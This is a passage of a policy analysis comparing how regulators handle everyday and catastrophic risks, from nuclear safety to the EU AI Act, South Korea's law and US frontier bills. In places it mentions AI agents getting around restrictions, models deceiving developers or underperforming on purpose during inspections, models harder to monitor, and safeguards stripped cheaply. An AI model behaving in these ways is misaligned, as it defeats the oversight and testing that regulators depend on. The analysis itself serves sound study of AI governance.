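| Routine dose to most nuclear workers | 50 millisieverts a year | Binding limit |
| Risk that an accident quickly kills an average person living within a mile of a plant | 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents, or roughly 1 in 2 million a year | Goal |
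| Risk that a plant causes a fatal cancer in someone living within ten miles | 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes, or roughly 1 in 500,000 a year | Goal |
| Severe damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year | Benchmark |
| Large, early release of radiation | 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year | Benchmark |

Inspectors can measure a routine radiation dose with an instrument, but they can't directly observe whether a reactor's chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000 a year. A reactor that exactly met that benchmark would probably never have an accident in its lifetime, and neither would one with ten times the risk. Engineers therefore use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the probability of a rare accident from the probabilities of more common failures.

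In a simplified, made-up example, a plant loses power from the grid once every 20 years. It has two backup generators, and each fails to start one time in 50. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 2,500. When both fail, the operators don't restore power soon enough one time in ten. The chance of core damage by this route is 1/20 × 1/2,500 × 1/10, or 1 in 500,000 a year. The engineers repeat the calculation for every route they can think of, add the results and compare the total with 1 in 10,000. They also estimate how much radiation would escape and how many people it would kill, so they can compare the risk with the health goals.

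The method also shows which repairs would reduce the risk most. But it depends heavily on assuming that failures are independent. If both generators stand in a basement that can flood, they might fail together one time in 200, and the estimate rises from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 40,000. Something similar happened at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, when a tsunami flooded almost all the backup generators and three reactors melted down. By then the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and at least five had suffered severe core damage. That is about one per 2,900 reactor-years, more than three times the American benchmark. The comparison is rough, since most of those reactors were outside the United States and Chernobyl's design was unusually dangerous, but it is a good reason to treat the calculated figures as rough guides.

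In 2000 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to assess nuclear plants in seven separate categories. Two cover routine radiation exposure, one for workers and one for the public. Three concern accidents: the events that could start one, the equipment that should stop it, and the barriers that should contain the radiation. The other two are emergency planning and security. Low radiation doses to workers therefore can't offset a faulty cooling pump. The NRC also stations its own inspectors at each plant, so they have reason to check safety equipment even when nobody has complained.

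These arrangements have failed too. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold back the pressure. The plant's performance indicators had not shown a problem. The NRC's Inspector General found that the agency had let the owner postpone an inspection, largely to save the owner money. The nuclear case shows that one regulator can monitor both everyday and catastrophic risks, though it may not always do so.

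### Separate measures and protected staff

The number of regulators explains little about how these cases turned out. The FSA and the NRC each regulated both everyday and catastrophic risk, but the FSA neglected one while the NRC mostly kept up with both. Two agencies regulated explosion risk at Texas City, and both missed the warning signs. The way regulators measured risk seems to have mattered more. BP and OSHA relied on a measure of everyday safety that barely reflected the risk of disaster, and the FSA took calm markets as a sign that banks were safe.

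An AI regulator that covered both kinds of risk would therefore need separate measures for catastrophic risk, preferably ones that change before a disaster. The Baker Panel called these leading indicators, such as the share of equipment overdue for inspection. For a frontier developer, they might include how many known security weaknesses it has not fixed, or how often its agents get around restrictions during internal use. The panel warned that such indicators are imperfect, since equipment can fail even when every inspection is up to date. Developers could also learn to improve the numbers without improving safety, much as managers at Texas City ticked off checks that nobody had properly carried out.

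Measures are of little use without staff who have the time and skill to act on them. OSHA understood in 1990 that it should inspect for catastrophic risk, but it did not protect the staff time this needed. Most of its thorough inspections followed an accident, a complaint or a referral. Contra Costa County in California had a better system, in which five engineers inspected each of 48 hazardous plants every three years. A law could similarly require an AI regulator to inspect every frontier developer on a fixed schedule, regardless of its backlog of complaints about other AI systems or the share of its staff the inspections took. This would protect the inspections in quiet years, which is when the FSA's attention drifted.

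### How far does the comparison with AI go?

These industries had long accident records. Pumps, valves and generators fail often enough for engineers to count the failures, and probabilistic risk assessment depends on those counts. Nobody has comparable data on how often a frontier model will try to deceive its developer, and a rate from one model may not hold for the next. A developer could still use the method to find weak points, for example by listing every safeguard that would have to fail before someone could steal a model. But an estimated chance of losing control of a model, such as "1 in 10,000 a year", would mostly reflect the assumptions behind it.

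The older technologies were also much more stable. The stack at Texas City dated from the 1950s, and engineers had known for years that its design was unsafe. AI models can gain new abilities within months. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) criticises the EU's AI Act for assuming that officials can identify risks in advance and that those risks stay the same in different settings. It favours continuous monitoring and categories that change with experience. This criticism would apply even more strongly to an AI regulator that copied the NRC's fixed benchmarks.

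Physical equipment can't deliberately underperform during an inspection, as a capable AI model might. A refinery accident also has geographical limits. BP's own worst-case scenario for its Texas City refinery was a toxic release that could reach 25 miles, an area with 550,000 residents. The rest of the country could have sent help and then changed the rules, which may not be possible after an AI catastrophe.

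Finally, the four cases are not a representative sample. Three are well known because something went badly wrong, and official inquiries rarely examine regulators that handled both kinds of risk without a disaster. Inquiries also work backwards from the accident, so warnings that managers heard among hundreds of others can look obvious afterwards. The finding about injury rates is the most reliable lesson, because it rests on a causal explanation as well as hindsight, and because British investigators gave BP the same warning after accidents at its Grangemouth plant in 2000. The evidence for splitting or merging regulators is much weaker. To test which works better, researchers would need to compare many split and merged regulators, including those that had no disasters.

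## What happens when one law covers both?

The European Union and South Korea have each put rules on present harms and catastrophic risks into a single statute. The EU's AI Act, the older and more detailed of the two, contains two largely separate sets of rules, one for uses of AI and one for AI models. The timetables for these two sets have been much further apart since July 2026.

### Rules on uses and rules on models

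The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act classified AI by its intended use. The legal scholar Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that this draft did not include general-purpose models. The European Parliament and national governments were still negotiating when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and they added a chapter on these models before adopting the Act in 2024.

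The rules on uses have four levels, which Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026) describe in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*:

- The Act bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring.
- High-risk systems carry the heaviest duties. They include AI for listed purposes, such as hiring, credit and biometric identification, and AI that serves as a safety part of a regulated product, such as a lift.
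- Chatbots must tell people that they are talking to a machine, and deepfakes need a label.
- Spam filters, video games and most other AI face few duties or none.

Not every system in a listed area counts as high-risk, as the law firm Lewis Silkin points out in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). But a tool that ranks job applicants almost certainly does.

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models apply however the model is used. Every developer must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also notify the Commission. *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, further requires that developer to test the model, partly by trying to make it misbehave,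 to assess and reduce the systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model against attackers.

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the values a model learns) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). For a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that the developer can still argue that the model's specific characteristics make it safe enough. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is equally capable, and can amend the threshold itself.

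A hiring tool is therefore high-risk whether it runs on a frontier model or a crude formula, and a frontier model is subject to systemic-risk duties even if no employer uses it. This is sensible because use better predicts present harms, while capability better predicts catastrophic risk. But it also means a single product can come under both sets of rules.

### One hiring tool, three companies

Suppose a software company builds a hiring tool on another company's frontier model and sells it to an employer. The table gives each company's main duties under the Act.

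| Company | Main duties | Authority | Duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Give the software company the technical information it needs; test for and reduce systemic risks; secure the model; report serious incidents | AI Office | August 2025 |
| Software company | Manage the tool's risks; check its data for bias; keep records; make human oversight possible; register the tool; report serious incidents | National authority | December 2027 |
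| Employer | Follow the instructions; assign a competent person to oversee the tool; keep its logs; tell workers and applicants about it | National authority | December 2027 |

The model developer's duties apply even if it sells the model only inside other products, according to *Recital 114*, an explanatory passage in the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

The software company might take on the developer's duties too if it retrained the model heavily. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the developer of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this approach spares the vast majority of developers who build on existing models. Sparing a company that adapts a model to read CVs is reasonable, but the MIT researchers who removed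 a model's safeguards for about $200 would also have fallen far below the limit.

Which authority is responsible for the tool can depend on who owns it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Omnibus, amended the AI Act in July 2026. The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for a system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it. Exceptions cover areas such as critical infrastructure and the courts, but not hiring. If the model developer bought the software company, supervision of the hiring tool would move from a national authority to the AI Office, even if the tool itself stayed the same. The employer would still answer to its national authority.

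Suppose the tool unfairly marks down women who have taken time off to raise children. If the companies are separate, the national authority can order the software company to fix the tool. But the fault may lie in the model, which the national authority does not regulate. The authority can ask the AI Office for information about the model, and the Office has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. If the companies belong to one group, the authority has to ask the AI Office to take up the whole case, and the Office has four months to say whether it will.

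These handovers could be slow, but sharing a statute makes them easier than they might be under separate laws. The AI Office may use evidence from its investigations of AI systems only to enforce the AI Act. Since the Act also covers models, evidence about the hiring tool could presumably support a case about the model inside it. Two separate laws might not allow that. For example, according to the Omnibus's explanatory passages, officials can use evidence from an AI Act case to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, or vice versa, only if the company agrees.

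The expanded AI Office oversees both catastrophic risks from frontier models and everyday harms from many of the products built on them, a combination similar to the one Britain's Financial Services Authority handled badly before 2008. Anyone can send the Office complaints about those products. The Omnibus promises the Office adequate resources, subject to the EU's budget procedure, but does not reserve any staff for catastrophic risk.

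### Which systemic risks count?

The Act defines systemic risk much more broadly than catastrophe. The term covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through products built on those models. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. *Recital 110*, on the European Commission's website for the Act, gives examples that include weapons development and models that copy themselves, but also discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy.

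The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is narrower. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must always assess four risks:

1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon.
2. Loss of control.
3. Cyber offence, such as a model that finds and exploits weaknesses in other people's computers.
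4. Harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to change people's beliefs or behaviour at scale.

They must also look for other systemic risks, using what they know about the model and about past incidents. They have to consider everything the legal definition covers, including fundamental rights and society. If they find another systemic risk, they must analyse it and keep it at an acceptable level, as with the four.

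Critics objected to this division while the experts were still drafting. The first draft, in November 2024, put large-scale discrimination on its main list of systemic risks. Later drafts moved it to a list of risks for companies to consider. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act protested that this made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary, although the legislators had agreed otherwise. The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil-liberties group, made a similar complaint.

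The narrower list can be defended on the wording of the Act, which requires a systemic risk to be specific to highly capable models. Far simpler software also discriminates, as Amazon's hiring tool did. But this doesn't rule out discrimination that spreads because fifty companies built their hiring tools on the same model, which is hard to distinguish from the spread "at scale" that the legislators had in mind. Another defense is that developers can test a model's knowledge of pathogens before release, whereas the fairness of a hiring tool depends on an employer's data and instructions that the model developer never sees. But that reasoning would also exclude manipulation, whose effects also depend on who uses the model and on whom.

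In that case, none of the four specified risks would cover the bias. Whether the model developer had to address it as a systemic risk would depend on the developer's own search for further risks. Stelling and colleagues found that companies have been bad at such searches.

The Code can't change the law, and companies may comply another way if they can show the Commission that it is adequate. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission may read the definition more broadly than the Code's list suggests. When its enforcement powers began, it listed threats to fundamental rights alongside the four risks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act,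 putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). If the AI Office enforces the Act on that broader reading, the critics will have lost less than they feared.

### Why the high-risk rules are late

The Omnibus postponed most of the duties on high-risk systems but left the timetable for models alone.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans in the original Act | February 2025 | Unchanged |
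| Duties on new general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers over model developers | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

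For at least sixteen months, the AI Office can fine a developer for neglecting the risk of losing control of its model, while no authority can fine the maker of a biased hiring tool under the high-risk rules. Applicants still have some protection from older laws on discrimination and data protection. But those laws mostly rely on applicants to suspect a problem, whereas the AI Act would require the maker to look for bias before selling the tool.

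Some tools may be exempt for longer, because a high-risk system on the market before the deadline has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could start selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same design for years without meeting the new duties. Hiring software changes often, so the exemption may not last long in most cases, but it gives companies a reason to release products early and put off improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

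The official reasons for the delay are practical, although it looks like good evidence for the distraction argument because a present harm has had to wait while the rules on catastrophe went ahead. The technical standards that companies need were late, and so were the national authorities. By March 2026, only eight of the EU's 27 members had told the Commission about their single contact point for enforcement, which was due in August 2025, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Companies had also lobbied for lighter rules, and the Commission wanted to make Europe more competitive.

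The rules on models were easier to start because they needed one central office and a code of practice, and involved relatively few companies. The high-risk rules depended on 27 governments and on separate standards for products as different as lifts and exam-marking software. These rules would probably have been late even in a separate law.

The Omnibus also shows that legislators can extend an existing statute to new dangers fairly quickly, as Tokson and colleagues argued. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material from its Grok tool appeared on the platform. By July, the EU had added the ban on such systems to the AI Act, and it took effect five months later. A separate law might well have taken years. But legislators used the same amending law to postpone the duties on hiring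 tools. They can weaken a shared statute as easily as they can extend it, so groups that care about only one part of it have to watch every amendment.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand information from model developers, evaluate their models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

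The Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Some requests concerned security, independent evaluation and how developers monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The requests to these companies had little to do with discrimination or catastrophe, since the summaries mainly help copyright holders find out whether a company has used their work.

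The Hugging Face intrusion was an early test of the EU AI Act. OpenAI reported it to the AI Office, but Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details about recent incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

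In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, three advocacy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked the Commission to follow its questions with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties rely on what developers report about themselves, and asked that the EU be able to check claims about computation and test results independently. This reliance is a serious weakness, because a regulator that depends on a developer's account of its own tests, like an inspector who reads only the injury statistics, does not examine the risks directly.

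The AI Office had apparently not fined any model developer by early December. This may not be a failure, since regulators normally ask questions before punishing anyone, and a badly prepared fine might not survive in court. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind an earlier appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The EU also faces political pressure against enforcement. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies.

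Work on present harms continued. The rules on labelling AI content took effect in August, and the Commission opened tools for complaints and whistleblowers. In November it published a draft template for fundamental rights assessments. Some deployers of high-risk systems, mainly public bodies and companies that provide public services, must carry out these assessments from December 2027. This is useful preparation, but nobody yet knows whether national authorities will enforce the high-risk rules well.

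### Is the AI Act one framework?

The AI Act is one statute with multiple regulators and multiple methods of assessing risk. National authorities will supervise most hiring tools, while the AI Office supervises models and a growing share of systems. Officials classify a hiring tool by its purpose and a model by its capability or training computation. They have no common scale for comparing a biased hiring tool with a model that might help someone make a weapon.

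Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defends the Act as "a clear, risk-based and durable framework" in Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Act is less clear than she suggests, because a company's takeover can change which regulator oversees its product. A better argument for the Act is that it connects the two systems. A model developer must give technical information to companies that build on its model. If it doesn't, those companies can report it to the AI Office through a channel described in The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Separate laws could create the same connections, but their drafters would have to plan for them.

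It is harder to tell which rules cover cumulative effects. The definition of systemic risk extends to society as a whole, so in principle it could cover a slow loss of public trust. But the Code doesn't require companies to assess that risk every time, and the high-risk rules mostly apply to one system at a time. If many individually lawful systems together eliminated a profession, it would be unclear which company, if any, had broken a rule.

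The Act is therefore best described as two frameworks under one title, with useful links between them. If its drafters had merged them much further, they would probably have applied the wrong tests to one kind of risk.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, describe the country's approach as combining development policy with a comprehensive AI statute. The Act supports research, data centres and training, and it imposes duties on companies.

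South Korea's law also regulates AI both by its use and by the computation used to train it. Its "high-impact" category resembles the EU's high-risk category and includes AI used in health care, energy, transport, loan decisions and hiring. Companies that provide high-impact AI must manage its risks, explain its results as far as they reasonably can, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records. Separate safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers must identify and reduce risks throughout these systems' lives, monitor safety incidents and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Companies must also tell users when they are using generative AI and label its output. Unlike the EU, South Korea did not ban any uses.

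The developer of the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP model in the earlier example would have systemic-risk duties in Europe but no comparable duties in South Korea. South Korea's rules for the most powerful systems apply only if a system meets the computation threshold, is technically advanced and poses broad risks to life, safety or basic rights. When the law took effect, officials acknowledged that no existing model met all these conditions, though that may soon change.

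The high-impact category may also have covered almost nothing. Officials reportedly gave fully self-driving vehicles as the only clear example at the time, partly because a person still makes the final decision in many other uses. If having a recruiter make the final decision keeps a hiring tool out of the category, the law will not cover many of the tools most likely to discriminate, since recruiters may approve whatever the software recommends.

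The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. It also said it would investigate companies during that time only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the EU's maximum fine for breaking the rules on models would be €600 million. A fine of $20,000 would make no difference to such a company, although a public order to correct its behaviour might.

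Industry and human rights lawyers both raised early concerns. In a survey by Startup Alliance, a Korean industry group, 98% of AI start-ups said they were not ready to comply, and many found the definitions vague. Human rights lawyers complained that the Act mostly protects "users", who may be the hospitals, banks and employers that buy AI systems, and gives little to the patients and applicants those systems assess. The Act includes a general principle that affected people should be able to get an explanation, but the lawyers wanted stronger rights. The government argues that a light law with time to adjust will build trust in AI without holding back Korean companies.

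South Korea's law is closer to a single framework than the EU's in one respect, because one ministry leads on both high-impact uses and the most powerful systems. The law still uses different tests for the two. The ministry is also responsible for promoting the AI industry, which gives it a conflict of interest like the Minerals Management Service's. Because the grace period suspends fines for both kinds of risk, officials have not yet had to choose between them.

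## What happens when separate laws cover them?

The United States, the United Kingdom and China have no general AI statute like the EU's AI Act. Each deals with present harms and catastrophic risks through separate laws or separate public bodies. American states pass laws one at a time, and the same attorney general often enforces several of them. In Britain, existing regulators oversee uses of AI, while an institute without legal powers studies severe risks. China issues rules for one kind of AI service at a time, and one regulator is responsible for many of them.

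### American laws on frontier models and on present harms

Most binding American rules on AI come from the states. The table compares two state laws on frontier models with four laws on present harms. Only the deepfake law is federal.

| Law | Regulated party | Trigger | Main duties | Enforcer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million a year | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risk; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
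| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risk; report incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| California SB 243, on companion chatbots | Companies that offer the chatbots | Offering a chatbot that can meet people's social needs | Tell users it is a machine if they might think otherwise; have a procedure for suicidal users; add safeguards for children | Injured users, through lawsuits | At least $1,000 per violation |
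| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended from 2026 | Employers | Using AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion | Avoid discriminatory effects; tell workers about the AI | State human rights agencies and courts | Compensation and orders such as back pay |
| Take It Down Act, on intimate deepfakes | People who publish the images; online platforms | Publishing an image without consent; a victim's request to remove it | Do not publish; platforms must remove the image within 48 hours | Federal prosecutors; Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child; fines for platforms |
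| Colorado's act, as replaced in 2026 | Companies that make or use automated decision systems | A consequential decision, such as one about a job or a loan | Mainly to notify the people affected | State attorney general | Consumer-protection penalties |

Illinois's SB 315 is a third frontier law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the three laws as closely related. The summary explains a federal bill that would override all of them.

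The frontier laws apply based on how much computation went into a model, and the others based on what somebody does with AI. The EU makes the same distinction within one statute, so both approaches divide duties similarly. The laws differ more in who can enforce them. Users can sue under California's chatbot law, whereas only the attorney general can enforce SB 53's safety duties. This fits Shavell's analysis fairly well, since lawsuits are well suited to harms that recur and have identifiable victims. But the frontier penalties are small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue, whereas the EU's maximum is at least 3%.

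A separate law for a present harm does not guarantee that the harm gets attention. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to have certain hiring tools independently audited for bias. The city relied mostly on complaints to enforce this, and it received two in two years. City officials checked 32 companies and found one problem. The state comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and, in December 2025, reported at least 17 possible violations. Applicants probably complained so rarely because they didn't know that software had assessed them.

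Colorado's experience helps in judging the delay in Europe. Its 2024 act would have required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination by high-risk AI systems. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had sued over the original act, but the state rewrote it before any court ruled.

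Colorado's discrimination rules were delayed and then weakened, even though the statute did not also cover frontier models. The more likely cause, as with the EU's high-risk rules, is that the rules affect a very large number of businesses, which makes them expensive to apply and gives them many opponents.

### A harm that none of these laws covers

Suppose a general-purpose chatbot regularly gives people the wrong dose of a common medicine, and 60 of them die over a year. That is above the 50-death threshold in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. But the definition would not cover these deaths, because it requires them to result from a single incident in which the model helps with a weapon, commits something like a crime without human oversight, or evades control.

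The laws on present harms don't fit this case either. California's chatbot law mainly addresses suicide, children and people who mistake the software for a person. The Illinois and Colorado laws don't apply because no employer or lender made a decision about the victims. The families could still sue under ordinary liability law, and might well win. But none of the laws in the table would have required the company to test the chatbot's medical advice beforehand, or to tell officials when the first ten people died.

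A legislature could close this gap with a law on medical advice, but only if it noticed the gap. The AI Act might do slightly better, because its definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to public health that spreads at scale. That would depend on whether the model was powerful enough for the systemic-risk rules to apply and whether its developer looked for the problem.

### Utah's attempt to combine them

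Utah considered a bill in 2026 that covered both kinds of risk. HB 286, by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, applied to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fell on those earning at least $500 million a year. These larger developers would have had to publish a public safety plan. They would also have needed a child protection plan if they ran a chatbot with a million monthly users that children could foreseeably access. Companies would have had to report safety incidents to one state office within 15 days.

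HB 286 passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill then died in the Senate.

Tokson and colleagues suggested that concern about catastrophe could win support for rules on present harms. In Utah, the child protection plans and the frontier safety plans failed together. A separate bill on children might have survived, because the Trump administration had said it did not want to override state child-safety laws. But nobody tried one with the same contents, so this is a guess. Fiefia intends to reintroduce his bill next session.

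### What Congress has considered

In a legislative framework published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework covered subjects as different as child safety and workforce training. EPIC dismissed it that day, saying it did much to promote dangerous AI and offered little protection. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, was more willing to negotiate. AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026) quotes her as wanting a federal standard to assure people that AI was safe, reliable, respectful of their work and not a danger to national security.

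In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, produced a broad draft called the Great American AI Act, which was close to a joint law. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), it covered cybersecurity, the workforce, education, research and international cooperation as well as catastrophic risks, and industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it. In July they turned to a separate law, introducing the much narrower FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Obernolte's office describes as developed from the same framework.

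The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines much as SB 53 does. It has three levels of duties, and a company at a higher level must also meet the duties below it:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish and follow a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year.
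- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also hire a licensed outside organisation to assess whether its precautions were adequate.

The federal bill combines the usual compute threshold with a spending test like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. It also improves on the state laws by covering loss of control even when it doesn't cause death or injury, which the states' definition of a critical safety incident requires. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion under the bill, although lawyers could argue over the meaning of "loss of control", which the bill doesn't define.

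The bill would also give the Secretary of Commerce a power that would have been useful in that case. The Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An order issued on preliminary evidence would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Fines for disobeying could reach $10 million per violation per day. The time limits and the right to a quick hearing seem sensible for such a drastic power, but it is less reassuring that the power would belong to a department whose main job is to promote American business.

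The standard for precautions is also open to criticism, because the outside organisations would judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $100 billion in benefits a year and has a 0.5% annual chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $50 billion a year, so the model could pass. Its developer would collect a good share of the benefits, while the whole country would bear the risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goals limit the risk itself, however valuable the electricity is. The test would also be a poor one to extend to present harms, since anti-discrimination law doesn't let an employer justify rejecting women by showing that the savings exceed the harm to them.

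On 7 October Cantwell released an outline of six principles for dealing with "catastrophic risks and other AI harms" together, whereas the FRONTIER Act separates them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes much of it, says the outline proposes independent audits and incident reports alongside child safety, fairness in consequential decisions and worker training partly funded by AI companies. The worker training makes it one of the few American proposals that also address a cumulative effect.

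Cato points out an inconsistency in the outline that matters for a joint law. The introduction says that no covered model should go on sale before an independent audit, but the section on audits does not repeat this. The rule would resemble the safety case that Bengio and colleagues want if it applied only to frontier models, but extending it to every CV-sorting program would amount to licensing ordinary software. Cato fears an "FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that approves medicines, though some people want one for the most dangerous models.

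Several other proposals deal mainly with severe risks. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes a planned ban on superintelligence and a bill that would require developers to keep a way to shut down advanced systems. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were also working on a draft. Semafor reported that Cruz described its subject as catastrophic risks involving "biological or nuclear threats".

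None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July. In November, Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and Trahan began rewriting the bill for the new Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so even the original version would have to be reintroduced.

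Congress's committee structure may also favour separate laws. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI because they wanted to protect their own committees' powers. A committee that controls only part of the subject has a strong reason to write a law on that part.

### Which state laws would survive?

Federal law can override state law, which American lawyers call preemption. The proposals to do this treat catastrophic risks and present harms quite differently.

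| Proposal | State laws on catastrophic risk | State laws on present harms | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Justice Department may challenge them in court | Justice Department may challenge them in court | In force |
| White House framework, March 2026 | A light national standard would replace burdensome laws | A light national standard would replace burdensome laws | Request to Congress |
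| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Three-year bar on state rules for developing models | Bar aimed at development, not use | Draft |
| FTC policy statement, July 2026 | Not its main subject | Would treat laws like Colorado's as overridden where they conflict with federal rules | Proposal |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Would bar state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | Mostly left alone | In committee |
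| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Stronger state laws would survive | Mostly left alone | Summary only |
| Cantwell's outline, October 2026 | Silent | Silent | Outline |

The executive branch has put the most pressure on laws against discrimination, such as Colorado's. The December order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would bar "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas that California, New York and Illinois regulate, but keep state rules on deployers, users and children. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at those three states' existing frontier laws, despite the word "new".

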